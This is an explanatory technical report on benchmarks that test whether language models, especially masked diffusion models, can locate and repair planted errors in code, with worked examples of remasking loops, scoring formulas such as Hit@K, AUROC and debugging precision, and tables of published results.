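# Benchmarks for self-correction in generative models: testing whether a model can find and fix errors in a given text

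## What is self-correction, and how can a diffusion language model revise its own text?

Self-correction is a language model's ability to find and fix errors in existing text, usually its own. It is hard to measure because a correct final answer does not show whether the model fixed its draft or wrote a new one. Some benchmarks address this by giving the model a complete text with an error at a known place. Program code works well for this because a computer can run the corrected code to check it.

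The Python function below should return True for prime numbers and False for everything else. One symbol in it is wrong.

```
def is_prime(n):
    if n <= 1:
        return False
    for k in range(2, n):
        if n - k == 0:
            return False
    return True
```

The function closely follows an example that *Corrective Diffusion Language Models* (Zhang, Peng and colleagues, 2025) uses to illustrate its Code Revision Benchmark (CRB), a collection of short programs with planted errors. The error is the minus sign in the fifth line. The original had a percent sign, which in Python gives the remainder of a division, so the line checked whether k divides n. With the minus sign, it checks whether k equals n. That never happens, because the loop stops at n − 1, so the function returns True for every whole number from 2 upwards, including 9. The faulty program is still valid Python and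 runs without an error message.

Language models read and write text in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or single symbols. Here exactly one token is wrong, and correcting it involves three abilities. Error detection is judging whether the sequence contains any error. Error localisation is identifying which tokens are wrong. In-place repair is changing those tokens while keeping the rest. *Decomposing LLM Self-Correction* (Li, 2026) divides the work similarly for mathematical word problems, into judging whether a solution is wrong, naming the first wrong step and producing a solution with the right answer. Li's last task is looser than in-place repair, because a solution written from scratch also passes. A model could likewise pass every check on the prime-number function by discarding the body and writing a standard prime test from memory, without finding the minus sign.

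Self-correction also depends on what information the model receives. Somebody could run the function on 9, get True, and give the model that result along with the code. A separate critic model could point out the suspicious line. Zhang and colleagues cite Self-Edit, a 2023 system that revises generated code using test results and runtime errors, as a typical case of correction with outside feedback. A failed test reveals that there is an error, but seldom which token is wrong. In what Li and others call intrinsic correction, the model gets no such help and has only the text and its own probabilities. CRB measures intrinsic correction, because the graders run the tests but the model never receives the results.

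### Two ways of producing text

Most language models are autoregressive, meaning that they write one token at a time from left to right. Nie, Zhu and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Diffusion Models*, write the probability of a text of L tokens under such a model as a product:

$$P(x_1,\ldots,x_L) = \prod_{j=1}^{L} P(x_j \mid x_1,\ldots,x_{j-1})$$

An autoregressive model generates each token from the ones before it and never goes back to change one. Bie, Cao and colleagues (2026) point out in *LLaDA2.1* that such models can still correct themselves through extended reasoning. A model with a faulty function in its prompt can also write a better one underneath, but it has to generate the correction token by token. Zhang and colleagues counted the sequential forward passes (runs of the network) this takes with gpt-4.1-nano, a small OpenAI model. It needed a median of 30 when it wrote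 out only the passage to change and its replacement, and 89 when it rewrote the whole function. One round of diffusion repair takes two passes. Diffusion repair therefore takes fewer sequential steps but not necessarily less arithmetic, since each diffusion pass recomputes the full sequence while an autoregressive model reuses stored results for earlier tokens.

A masked diffusion language model, by contrast, is trained to fill in masked positions anywhere in a sequence, using the context on both sides. In the fifth line of the prime function, most of the evidence for the percent sign comes after it, in the comparison with zero and the instruction to return False. The model can use that evidence directly and can change the operator without changing the tokens after it.

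To generate text, a masked diffusion language model starts from a row of masks. At each step it predicts all the masked tokens, keeps some of the predictions and turns the others back into masks, which is called remasking. LLaDA, the eight-billion-parameter model of Nie and colleagues, can remask the predictions with the lowest confidence, but only those made in the current step. Once a token is kept, it never changes. *Remasking Discrete Diffusion Models with Inference-Time Scaling* (Wang, Schiff and colleagues, 2025) gives an example of the errors this can leave in place. Suppose a sentence could begin "They sell" or "She sells". If the model fills both positions in the same step, it chooses each word without knowing the other, so it may produce "She sell", which the ordinary procedure cannot correct. *Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* (2026) describes the same limitation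 in standard masked diffusion.

A diffusion network can predict any position again, but only if the generation procedure includes a step for doing so. The common claim that autoregressive models are stuck with their errors and diffusion models are not is therefore only partly right. Wang and colleagues added such a step, which gives each visible token some chance of being masked again during generation, and found that it works on models already trained in the usual way. This report uses "remasking" in this wider sense, to mean replacing a visible token with the mask symbol so that the model predicts it again.

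### What the training loss counts

Whether remasking helps depends on choosing the right tokens to remask, and here the usual training is of surprisingly little use. For each training text x, the procedure draws a mask ratio λ at random between 0 and 1. It then masks each token independently with probability λ, which gives a damaged sequence z. The network takes z and outputs, for every position, a probability for each token in its vocabulary. In the notation of Zhang and colleagues, with m for the mask symbol, the loss is

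$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = \mathbb{E}\left[-\sum_{i:\,z_i=m}\log p_\theta(x_i\mid z)\right]$$

Training adjusts the network to make this number small. The sum runs over masked positions only. Take the correct line from the prime function and mask two of its seven tokens, writing □ for a mask:

`if n □ k == □ :`

If the network gives the percent sign a probability of 0.5 and the zero a probability of 0.8, the loss is −log 0.5 − log 0.8, or about 0.92. The outputs at the other five positions do not affect the loss, which would be the same whether the network gave the visible "n" a probability of 0.99 or 0.01. No gradient flows from those outputs, so training never pushes them in any direction. Other groups weight the sum differently (Nie and colleagues divide by the mask ratio, for instance), but it still covers only the masked tokens.

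Kim, Kim and colleagues (2025), in *Fine-Tuning Masked Diffusion for Provable Self-Correction*, describe what a perfectly trained model would learn from this loss. At a masked position, the loss is smallest when the network's output equals the true distribution of the missing token given the context. The loss doesn't constrain the output at visible positions, so a network could reach the minimum and still output anything there.

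The training data also contain no sequences with wrong visible tokens, because every visible token in z is copied from the clean text. The network is therefore never penalized during this training for relying on the whole context. A self-correction benchmark, however, may give it a program with a minus sign where a percent sign belongs.

On *CDLM*, the project page for their paper, Zhang, Peng and colleagues call the confidence of visible tokens "essentially untrained and meaningless for error detection". "Essentially untrained" follows from the loss, but "meaningless" seems too strong. The same weights produce the outputs at masked and visible positions, so some of what the network has learned about filling blanks may well carry over to visible tokens, though how much would have to be measured.

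We can test a token in the form the model was trained on by hiding it, running the network, and looking up the probability of the original token. Kim and colleagues define a token's quality as this probability. For the faulty line, we would mask the minus sign and check the probability of a minus sign in the gap. Each token needs its own pass, so a function body of 60 tokens would need 60 passes before any repair began. Kim and colleagues therefore train a small addition to the network that estimates all these values in one pass, while Zhang and colleagues train the model on visible errors.

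### The refinement loop

Kim and colleagues observe that the various correction methods for masked diffusion score the visible tokens, then remask those with poor scores. CRB uses token confidence as the score, which is the probability the model gives to the current token at a position, given the whole sequence. Zhang and colleagues' loop works as follows.

1. Run the network once over the whole sequence. Fill any masked position with its most probable token and leave the visible tokens alone.
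2. Look up the token confidence at every position open to editing. In CRB that is the function body; the signature and the written description stay fixed.
3. Remask each of those tokens whose confidence is at or below a threshold, which is 0.9 in CRB. If there are none, stop.
4. Go back to the first step. After T rounds of remasking, make one last pass that only fills masks.

Each round is one refinement step, and T rounds take at most T + 1 passes. The first pass has nothing to fill in because the program is already complete.

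The revised version of the paper defines token confidence as the probability the model gives to the token actually present in the text. The December 2025 version used the probability of the model's most likely token instead. The two can differ widely when the token present is wrong. For example, if the text contains an incorrect minus sign, and the model gives the percent sign a probability of 0.95 and the minus sign 0.02, the confidence is 0.95 under the earlier definition and 0.02 under the revised one.

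When a diffusion language model revises its own half-finished output, it can use information from earlier steps. One variant by Wang and colleagues stores the probability each token had when the model first wrote it. A complete program supplied by somebody else has no such record, so the model must first choose what to remask from a single pass over visible tokens. The usual training never supervised the model's outputs for those tokens.

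Here is one round on an eight-token line. The line, the confidences and the fixed description above the line are all invented. The description reads "return the mean of the n numbers in xs", but the line multiplies by n where it should divide.

| Token | Confidence (invented) | First pass | After second pass |
|---|---|---|---|
| `mean` | 0.71 | remask | `mean` |
| `=` | 0.99 | keep | `=` |
| `sum` | 0.96 | keep | `sum` |
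| `(` | 0.99 | keep | `(` |
| `xs` | 0.97 | keep | `xs` |
| `)` | 0.99 | keep | `)` |
| `*` | 0.22 | remask | `/` |
| `n` | 0.94 | keep | `n` |

Two tokens fall below the threshold. The asterisk is the error, and the second pass replaces it with a slash. The variable name `mean` was fine and scored low only because `avg` or `result` would have worked as well, and the second pass happens to put it back. With T = 1, the loop ends after two passes with a correct line.

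Kim and colleagues discuss the same kind of false alarm with the sentence "I _ to school", where "school" may score low simply because many other places would fit. They argue that remasking such a token cannot hurt, since the position was uncertain anyway. That is reasonable for a single token and a model with accurate probabilities, but the loop remasks several tokens at once and fills them in the same pass, which is how "She sell" came about. A subtler problem is that remasking can hide useful context. In the example, the name `mean` was one of the best clues that the line should divide, and it was hidden during the second pass. Without the description, which supplied the same clue, the asterisk might have come back.

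A larger T does not solve the problem either. Suppose the second pass restored `mean` with a probability of 0.74. With T = 2, the loop would remask it again for the same reason as before. Zhang and colleagues found that such repeated remasking is common. With LLaDA-8B and T = 4, the loop was still remasking something in the last round for 42% to 89% of programs, depending on the dataset and on how they had trained the model. The loop can also fail by keeping an error. If the asterisk had scored 0.93, the loop would have kept it, and no later round would have changed it unless a change elsewhere in the line lowered its score.

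Bie and colleagues' LLaDA2.1 overwrites a visible token directly, without masking it first, when the network gives a different token a probability above a set threshold. They trained it on randomly replaced tokens as well as masks. The design needs this training because it uses the output at a visible position both to detect an error and to choose the replacement. *Targeted Remasking* (2026) proposes turning suspect tokens back into masks instead of overwriting them. The output at the visible position is then used only to detect the error, and the new token is predicted from a mask. An ordinary masked diffusion model is trained only to fill masks, so it could be quite good at replacing a wrong token but still poor at detecting which tokens are wrong.

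Both methods keep the sequence length fixed, so they can swap the asterisk for a slash but cannot replace the single token `n` with the longer expression `len(xs)`. CRB therefore plants only errors that a model can fix by replacing tokens one for one.

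## Why does a test of writing code from a prompt not measure repair?

Code writing is usually tested by prefix completion, in which the model continues from a prompt. HumanEval, a set of 164 Python problems from 2021, gives the model a function's signature and a short description. The model writes the body, and graders run it against tests. The score, pass@1, is the share of programs that pass all their tests after one attempt. MBPP, another common set, gives a task description and three sample tests instead of a signature. Zhang and colleagues built CRB because diffusion language models were mostly evaluated on tests of this kind, which don't measure whether a model can locate errors or repair them in place.

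A test of writing code from a prompt does not measure repair, mainly because the prompt contains no error. In the completion version of the prime-number problem, the model gets only a function signature and a sentence asking it to return True for primes, so there is no mistaken minus sign to find. The model might write a faulty line and then correct it, but the score depends only on whether the finished function passes.

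The mismatch is greater for a masked diffusion language model. In a completion test, the function body starts as a row of masks, so the test measures only how well the model fills in masks, which is what it was trained to do. A repair loop has to find errors using the model's outputs at visible positions. Training doesn't cover those outputs, and a high completion score is little evidence of their quality.

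Giving the model a faulty program and asking for a working one does not ensure that the test measures repair. The model can ignore the faulty program and still pass the tests by writing the function from memory.

### Three quantities in one score

Say that a model has located an error if it picks out the wrong tokens as the ones to change. The pass rate on a debugging task is then

$$P(\text{pass}) = P(\text{located})\,P(\text{fixed}\mid\text{located}) + P(\text{not located})\,P(\text{passes anyway}\mid\text{not located})$$

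The first product is repair in the ordinary sense. The second covers programs that pass although the model never found the error, usually because it wrote the code afresh. Running the tests gives only the total. Here are two invented models with the same total:

| | Finder | Rewriter |
|---|---|---|
| P(located) | 0.90 | 0.10 |
| P(fixed, if located) | 0.80 | 0.90 |
| P(passes anyway, if not located) | 0 | 0.70 |
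| Pass rate | 0.72 | 0.72 |

The finder identifies nine errors in ten and repairs most of them. When it misses one, the program fails. The rewriter finds only one error in ten, but 70% of the time it can write a working function from the description, whether or not it found the error. Removing the description, or putting the faulty function in a long file where other code depends on its details, might lower the finder's pass rate only a little. The rewriter would have much less information to work from, and its pass rate could fall towards 0.09, the proportion of errors it both finds and repairs.

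A pass rate does put a floor under localisation if we know how well the model writes. Let p be the pass rate and r the probability of passing without locating the error. Even a model that fixed every error it located could not score more than P(located) + (1 − P(located)) × r, so

$$P(\text{located}) \ge \frac{p-r}{1-r}$$

With p = 0.72 and r = 0.2, the model must have located at least 65% of the errors. With r = 0.7, that minimum drops to about 7%, and once r reaches p, it is zero. So the better a model writes code, the less its debugging score indicates whether it can find errors. r is also hard to estimate. The model's pass rate from scratch on the same problems is a natural choice, but the programs where it misses the error may also be the ones it finds hard to write.

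Ruling out rewrites removes the second term, but the score is still the share of errors the model locates multiplied by the share of those it fixes. A model that locates half the errors and fixes 90% of those scores 0.45, and so does a model that locates 90% and fixes half of those.

### Writing a program and then failing to mend it

If writing ability carried over to repair, a model should be good at repairing programs it wrote itself. Zhang and colleagues tested this on HumanEval with the diffusion models LLaDA-8B, Dream-7B and Open-dCoder-0.5B. They had each model generate programs and kept those that passed all their tests. They then replaced one token in each program with another of the same type (one operator with another, for example), as CRB does, and gave the program back to the model that had written it. The model ran the usual refinement loop, with T rounds of remasking.

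| T | LLaDA-8B (% repaired) | Dream-7B (% repaired) | Open-dCoder-0.5B (% repaired) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 55.0 | 52.8 | 20.3 |
| 2 | 57.1 | 54.8 | 34.2 |
| 3 | 57.7 | 40.2 | 34.4 |
| 4 | 58.0 | 42.7 | 33.6 |

Each model in this experiment was given programs it had written correctly, with one token changed, yet no model repaired more than 58% of them. The experiment also addresses an objection to CRB, which plants errors in reference solutions by human programmers. A model might fail to repair those because the style is unfamiliar, and using the model's own programs removes that explanation.

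The columns can't be used to rank the models, because each model was tested on a different set of programs, the ones it could solve. Some of the original successes may also have been lucky. In a separate test, Open-dCoder solved 19% of HumanEval problems with one sample each and 37% when only one of ten samples had to be correct, so it solves many problems only some of the time. That weakens the claim that the model "knows" each program, though the repair task supplies every token but one.

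Repeated revision broke some of Dream-7B's working programs. Its pass rate fell by almost 15 points between the second and third rounds, so at least that share of programs passed after two rounds and failed after three.

These pass rates come closer to measuring repair than those of an ordinary debugging task, because the loop keeps every token whose confidence is above 0.9 and so cannot easily rewrite the program from scratch. If it keeps the wrong token, the program can pass only if a change elsewhere happens to compensate. But for the programs that failed, the table does not show whether the loop left the error in place, filled the gap wrongly or broke something else. Some of the fine-tuning that Zhang and colleagues tried also raised repair scores while lowering scores for code written from scratch, so the two abilities do not always improve together.

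### Equal pass rates from different edits

The opposite case is a small autoregressive model, gpt-4.1-nano, which scored nearly the same with two ways of editing. Zhang and colleagues tested it on 3,213 CRB programs with one wrong token each. Its pass rate was 0.802 when it rewrote the whole function and 0.790 when it wrote only the edit.

The 0.802 alone does not show whether the model found the wrong token or rewrote each function from scratch. It may well have copied most functions with one token altered, but Zhang and colleagues do not report how much the text changed. The 0.790 is more informative. The median edit-only reply fitted both the old passage and the new one into 30 tokens, so a typical edit covered about a line, and it nearly always had to include the error to pass. We therefore know from the reply format, rather than from the tests, that the model had located most of the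 errors to within a line or so.

*Precise Debugging Benchmark* (2026) directly measures how much code models change. Language models inserted one-line bugs into working programs, and only bugs that made the tests fail were kept. The resulting set, PDB-Single, has 5,751 programs, each with up to four bugs at least three lines apart. A second set, PDB-Wild, has 484 programs with bugs that span several lines, some of them in files from real software repositories.

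The scoring compares the model's edits with a reference fix for each bug. Suppose a program has k bugs. Let |Eᵢ| be the number of lines in the reference fix for bug i, and |Ê| the total number of lines that the model changed. To judge bug i alone, the scorer takes the model's edit for that bug, applies the reference fixes for all the others and runs the tests. Let sᵢ be 1 if the program passes and 0 if it fails. Then

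$$\text{precision} = \frac{1}{|\hat{E}|}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i\,|E_i| \qquad\qquad \text{recall} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} s_i$$

The prime-number function has one bug on one line. A model that changes only that line has precision and recall of 1. A model that corrects the line and also rewords the other five lines of the body still passes the tests and has recall of 1, but its precision is 1/6.

The published figures use a more lenient precision. On PDB-Single, the scorer allows up to two extra lines per bug if the model's fix needs them. For example, a model that renames the loop variable has to change both the "for" line and the "if" line, and it can do so without lowering its precision. On PDB-Wild, the scorer allows one extra line.

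Recall also counts partial repair. Under a plain pass rate, a model that fixes three out of four bugs scores the same as one that fixes none.

In the main experiments the prompt told every model to make minimal edits. The table gives some of the results, in percent.

| Set | Model | Precision | Recall | Pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| PDB-Single | Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 71.8 | 81.4 | 75.7 |
| PDB-Single | Gemini 2.5 Pro | 71.4 | 83.5 | 78.1 |
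| PDB-Single | DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking | 45.0 | 71.2 | 79.0 |
| PDB-Single | GPT-5.1-Codex | 39.7 | 71.7 | 76.1 |
| PDB-Wild | Claude Opus 4.7 | 77.8 | 83.4 | 75.8 |
| PDB-Wild | Gemini 3.1 Pro | 77.8 | 85.6 | 85.1 |
| PDB-Wild | GPT-5.5 | 60.9 | 83.0 | 84.3 |

GPT-5.1-Codex and Claude Sonnet 4.5 pass almost the same share of PDB-Single, but GPT-5.1-Codex has little more than half the precision. Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 score within a point of each other on the PDB-Wild tests but differ by 17 points on precision. Those two were among the newest models compared, and newer ones have since come out. The PDB-Single scores also somewhat understate the models' performance, because the benchmark's makers removed programs that at least seven of nine models had repaired perfectly. On the unfiltered set, GPT-5.1-Codex has a precision of 50.3%, still the lowest of the nine.

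A model can find the bug and still score low on precision. The researchers inspected 240 imperfect patches by hand. Among those that passed the tests, 83.5% had a recall of 1, meaning the model had dealt with every bug but changed too much. Two thirds of this group altered correct code alongside the real fix, and only 7.8% were complete rewrites. The paper's subtitle, "Is Your Model Debugging or Regenerating?", therefore sets up too sharp a choice, because most of these models did debug the code but also made unnecessary changes.

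Recall below the pass rate is better evidence that some programs pass without the reference fixes. If the scorer could match every passing program's edits to its bugs, each of those programs would have a recall of 1, and average recall would be at least as high as the pass rate. For DeepSeek-V3.2-Thinking it is 7.8 points lower, so at least 7.8% of programs passed with some bug the scorer could not credit as fixed. The hand inspection traced 70% of such cases to heavy editing or restructured code. Another 20% were small fixes that worked equally well but differed from the reference, which is a fault of the measure, not the model.

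Precision also depends on the instructions. When the prompt no longer asked for minimal edits, Gemini 2.5 Pro's precision fell by 40 points and GPT-5.1-Codex's fell below 20%. Gemini's ability to find a bug presumably did not change with the wording, so precision partly measures how well a model avoids unnecessary edits.

Outside feedback did not give the models that restraint. In one setting, where they had three attempts and saw the tests and error messages, their pass rates and recall rose, but their precision mostly stayed level or fell. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, had the highest precision in that setting, at about 50%.

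For the simplest errors, the distinction matters less with strong autoregressive models. In a pilot with operator-style changes, close to the operator errors in CRB, frontier models reached at least 90% on both pass rate and precision, which means they fixed most of the errors and changed little else. The final benchmark uses bugs written by language models instead, partly because the simple ones no longer separated the models.

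Larger code-editing benchmarks use more realistic tasks, but most don't separately score whether the model finds the error. In SWE-bench, the model has to write a patch that resolves an issue reported in a real GitHub repository. CodeEditorBench covers several kinds of edits, including debugging. EditBench uses edits that a user requests in words. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* notes that scores in this area depend mainly on whether the final code passes tests. No model can rewrite a whole repository from memory, so to pass, it usually has to edit the right part of the right file. But it can still replace a whole function to fix one wrong line, and the test result will be the same as if it had changed only that line.

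### What developers of correction methods measure

Research on self-correction in diffusion models also relies heavily on generation scores. *Learn from Your Mistakes* (Schiff, Belhasin and colleagues, 2026) introduces ProSeCo, a method that trains a masked diffusion model to recover the original text from the model's own complete drafts. During generation, the model alternates between filling masks and correcting. In a correction step, it reads a full draft and predicts every position again, so no separate step marks suspect tokens. The main experiments measure pass rates on code, accuracy in mathematics, the properties of generated molecules and the quality of free text.

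Their results show how hard it is to read correction off such scores. The correction steps are optional, so Schiff and colleagues could test the same fine-tuned LLaDA-8B with and without them:

| Pass@1 (%) | HumanEval | MBPP |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 58.5 | 56.9 |
| ProSeCo training, no correction steps | 69.5 | 57.4 |
| ProSeCo training, with correction steps | 72.6 | 69.3 |

On HumanEval, the model gained 11 of its 14 points before any correction step ran, because training on its own mistakes had made it better at writing code. On MBPP, almost the whole gain came from the correction steps. The total gains were similar in size, so someone who saw only the first and last rows of the table might credit both to self-correction.

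Switching the correction steps on and off is a good control. As a second control, Schiff and colleagues ran the steps on the model with ordinary fine-tuning, which failed to correct its errors. The MBPP result is therefore evidence that the trained model improves its drafts, but it doesn't show whether the model changed a few wrong tokens or replaced half the program. The correction steps also use extra computation.

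*Remask, Don't Replace* (Yao, 2026) splits a correction method into a detector, which picks out suspicious tokens, and an action, which either overwrites or remasks them. With the detector held fixed, remasking gave higher task scores than overwriting. This comparison isolates the effect of the action, but it still measures the quality of the finished answer.

Yao's broader test covers 17 benchmarks, from mathematics to following instructions. LLaDA2.1-mini improved on 15 of them when remasking replaced its built-in overwriting, but it used two to three times as many forward passes. The largest gain was 3.66 points on HumanEval+ (HumanEval with more tests), or six more correct programs out of 164.

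*Generalized Discrete Diffusion with Self-Correction* also begins with generated text. Its measures include perplexity, which is low when another language model predicts the text well, and ratings by GPT-5.4. It also reports a "correction rate", the number of token changes during generation divided by the length of the text. The paper's model, SCDD, scores 0.75, compared with 0.40 for an earlier model, GIDD. But the rate counts every change as a correction, including a change from a right token to a wrong one.

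To find out whether the changes were useful, the researchers ran a test with planted errors, which is unusual in this group of papers. They replaced 5, 10, 20 or 50 tokens in ordinary web text with random ones and ran a single denoising step. SCDD changed nearly all the wrong tokens and restored 64% to 69% of them to exactly the original. Several words may fit in the same place in prose, so the rate of acceptable repairs is probably higher.

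The main results don't include how many correct tokens the model changed. This matters because a model that altered every token would also have changed all the wrong ones. With 50 planted errors, the correction step improved perplexity from 154.8 to 25.5. With only five, perplexity worsened slightly, from 22.0 to 23.8, which could come from poor replacements for the five tokens, needless changes elsewhere, or both.

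A correction method that works during generation sometimes cannot do a repair task at all. PRISM, a method by Kim and colleagues, scores tokens while the model is still writing. Its released generation code skips any block of text without masks, so it returns a complete program unchanged, errors included. Zhang and colleagues found this when they tried to test PRISM on CRB, and they had to adapt the method first. PRISM was designed for unfinished text, so this is not a defect, but its good generation scores did not show that it would need changes to do repair.

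### When only the result matters

When a function is short and self-contained, with a clear description and thorough tests, users seem to have no reason to care how a model produced it, as long as it works. For example, a newly written primality test is as useful to them as a repaired one.

Some evidence suggests that tests can be trustworthy enough for this purpose. *Precise Debugging Benchmark* reports on 216 patches that had passed the available tests but differed from the reference solution. LeetCode, a programming site that runs a larger hidden set of tests, accepted 212 of them. The four rejected patches had an average precision of 0.25, against 0.45 for the accepted ones. This is consistent with the idea that heavy rewriting hides faults, but four cases are far too few to establish it.

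The reply is weaker when other people have to work with the changed code. A reviewer must read every altered line, and other parts of a program may depend on behaviour that no test covers. Needless edits can also introduce bugs. In the same study's sample of failed patches with partly correct edits, 39% had fixed every original bug and introduced a new one. The pass rate counts these as failures but doesn't separate them from patches that missed the bug. The remedies differ, because a model that adds bugs needs to leave working code alone, while a model that misses them needs to get better at finding errors.

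Writing new code is an even weaker substitute for repair when the model has no good description of what the program should do. Old code often lacks one, and the faulty program may then be the best surviving record of its intended behavior. A model that starts over loses that record, so it has to find the error in the existing code.

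## How is finding an error scored apart from fixing it?

Zhang and colleagues score finding and fixing errors at two points in the same run. They take working programs from four datasets (HumanEval, MBPP, and versions of both with more tests, called HumanEval+ and MBPP+), replace one to five tokens in each, and keep the programs that then fail their tests. Because they planted the errors, they know which positions are wrong. They take the localisation scores from the first pass over the faulty program, before the model changes anything, and the repair score from running the program the model returns at the end.

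Here is an invented example with two errors. The description reads "return the price of n items after a discount of d", and the body is:

```
total = n * price + d
return price
```

The plus sign should be a minus sign, and the last word should be `total`. Leaving out the line break, the body has nine tokens. Suppose the first pass gives them these confidences:

| Token | Confidence | Status |
|---|---|---|
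| `total` | 0.30 | correct |
| `=` | 0.99 | correct |
| `n` | 0.92 | correct |
| `*` | 0.97 | correct |
| `price` | 0.95 | correct |
| `+` | 0.75 | wrong |
| `d` | 0.83 | correct |
| `return` | 0.99 | correct |
| `price` | 0.35 | wrong |

Let E be the set of wrong positions, C the set of correct ones, and cᵢ the confidence at position i. The confidence gap is the difference between two averages:

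$$\text{Gap} = \frac{1}{|C|}\sum_{i\in C} c_i - \frac{1}{|E|}\sum_{i\in E} c_i$$

The correct tokens average 0.85 and the wrong ones 0.55, so the gap is 0.30.

Hit@K looks at the ranking instead. Let B_K be the K least confident positions. For a single program,

$$\text{Hit@}K = \begin{cases}1 & \text{if } B_K \text{ contains a wrong token}\\ 0 & \text{otherwise}\end{cases}$$

and the published figure is the average over programs. The least confident token here is the first `total`, which is correct, so Hit@1 is 0. The final `price` comes next, so Hit@2 is 1, and so is Hit@5.

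The false positive rate is the share of correct tokens among the five least confident positions:

$$\text{FP@}5 = \frac{|B_5\cap C|}{5}$$

Those five positions hold `total`, the final `price`, the plus sign, `d` and `n`. Three of these tokens are correct, so the rate is 0.6. This is the best possible score for a program with two errors, because the other three positions must hold correct tokens. With n errors, the rate cannot fall below 1 − n/5.

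AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, compares every wrong token with every correct one. It is the share of pairs in which the wrong token has the lower confidence, with ties counting half:

$$\text{AUROC} = \frac{1}{|E|\,|C|}\sum_{i\in E}\sum_{j\in C}\left(\mathbf{1}[c_i<c_j]+\tfrac12\mathbf{1}[c_i=c_j]\right)$$

The example has 14 pairs. Each wrong token scores below six of the seven correct ones, so AUROC is 12/14, or 0.86. Random scores would give 0.5 on average.

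Repair has one measure, the share of N programs that pass their tests after T refinement steps:

$$\text{Pass@1}(T) = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{p=1}^{N}\mathbf{1}[\text{program } p \text{ passes after } T \text{ steps}]$$

With the usual threshold of 0.9, the loop remasks the first `total`, the plus sign, `d` and the final `price`. Suppose the next pass restores `d` and writes a minus sign. Because it fills all four gaps at once, it might also name the result `cost` in the first line but return `total` in the second. The program then crashes and scores 0 at T = 1. If a second round remasks the two names and makes them match, the program scores 1 at T = 2. The localisation scores are the same in both cases.

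### Large gaps with poor rankings

On programs with one error, Dream-7B has a gap of 0.578, by far the largest of the three pretrained models that Zhang and colleagues first tested, but its Hit@1 of 0.094 is the lowest. A model can have a large gap and a low Hit@1 because the gap averages over all the correct tokens, while a single correct token with low confidence is enough to make Hit@1 zero for a program.

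In a body of 56 tokens, the average length in one of the CRB sets, a model might have a confidence of 0.99 in each of 54 correct tokens, 0.05 in the other correct token, and 0.30 in the error. The gap would be 0.67, but Hit@1 would be 0.

AUROC can hide the same problem. In that example it is 54/55, or 0.98. Zhang and colleagues report both measures on HumanEval programs with one to five errors:

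| Model | AUROC | Hit@1 |
|---|---|---|
| LLaDA-8B | 0.944 | 0.175 |
| Dream-7B | 0.921 | 0.101 |
| Open-dCoder-0.5B | 0.840 | 0.242 |

Open-dCoder has the worst AUROC but the best Hit@1. For a program with one error and 55 correct tokens, an AUROC of 0.921 means that about four correct tokens are ranked as more suspicious than the error. A person checking the ten most suspicious tokens would probably still find the error, but a method that can change only one token would usually pick the wrong one.

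One odd token can distort Hit@1 across a whole dataset. Averaged over nine models, Hit@1 is 0.359 on HumanEval programs but 0.176 on HumanEval+, although the problems are the same. The difference is largely due to formatting, because HumanEval+ bodies start with a blank line, while nearly all HumanEval bodies start with code. That blank line is the least confident position in 61.6% of HumanEval+ programs, although it is never an error. AUROC barely changes between the two datasets, from 0.891 to 0.880.

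The refinement loop doesn't need the error to rank first either, because it remasks every token at or below the threshold. Dream-7B repairs 77.6% of one-error programs after one round, even though its Hit@1 is 0.094. The loop must have remasked the error in at least three quarters of these programs, unless other edits happened to compensate. The share of wrong tokens it remasks, reported with the number of correct tokens it remasks, would describe the loop better than Hit@1.

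The gap can even improve while repair gets worse. Zhang and colleagues trained twelve copies of Open-dCoder with error-supervised fine-tuning, which replaces some visible tokens with wrong ones and trains the model to predict the originals. The copies differed in α, the probability of replacing each visible token. Three of them scored as follows on HumanEval programs with one to five errors:

| α | Gap | Hit@5 | False positive rate | Pass@1, T = 1 | Pass@1, T = 4 |
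|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.194 | 0.807 | 0.710 | 0.110 | 0.240 |
| 0.7 | 0.481 | 0.913 | 0.617 | 0.207 | 0.278 |
| 0.9 | 0.572 | 0.874 | 0.635 | 0.140 | 0.163 |

As α rises from 0.7 to 0.9, the gap grows and every other score worsens. Someone who chose a model by its gap would pick the one that repairs the fewest programs after four rounds. Each row comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, but the fall from 0.278 to 0.163 is large.

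The false positive rates look high partly because the lowest possible rate averages 0.4 across programs with one to five errors. A rate of 0.617 means that the five least confident positions include 1.9 wrong tokens on average, out of an average of three in the program.

### More errors make hits easier

Zhang and colleagues do not give a chance baseline for Hit@K, but it is easy to work out. If a body has L tokens and n of them are wrong, a random ranking scores

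$$\text{Chance Hit@}K = 1-\binom{L-n}{K}\Big/\binom{L}{K}$$

For a 56-token body this gives:

| Wrong tokens | Chance Hit@1 | Chance Hit@5 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.8% | 8.9% |
| 2 | 3.6% | 17.2% |
| 3 | 5.4% | 24.9% |
| 4 | 7.1% | 32.0% |
| 5 | 8.9% | 38.5% |

These figures are only rough for CRB as a whole because they depend heavily on body length. In a 20-token body with one error, chance Hit@5 is already 25%. Programs with room for five errors are probably longer than average, which would lower the figure in the last row.

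By this standard, Dream-7B's Hit@1 of 9.4% is poor but still about five times chance. The baseline matters more when comparing programs with different numbers of errors. Open-dCoder's Hit@1 rises from 14.7% with one error to 32.5% with four, yet its gap shrinks slightly, from 0.106 to 0.089. The rise probably comes from having more targets rather than from better recognition of errors. If each of four errors independently had a 14.7% chance of ranking first, Hit@1 would reach about 47%, well above the observed 32.5%.

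As the number of errors in a program rises, Hit@K rises but Pass@1 falls. Finding any one of the errors is enough for Hit@K, while a program usually passes only if the model fixes all of them. Open-dCoder's Pass@1 after one round drops from 0.143 with one error to 0.017 with four. Much of the divergence comes from how the two scores are calculated, though it can look as if the model gets better at finding errors and worse at fixing them.

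Because the score comes from running the final program, a formatting error can also count as a failed repair. One fine-tuned version of LLaDA-8B learned to write markdown code fences, the rows of three backticks that mark code in documents, which Python cannot run. The model's Pass@1 after one round was 0.530 on the raw output and 0.725 after Zhang and colleagues cut off each program at its first fence.

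### Which probability counts as confidence?

Every localisation score above depends on how confidence is defined. The revised CRB paper defines it as the probability of the token already in the text, while the first version used the highest probability of any token.

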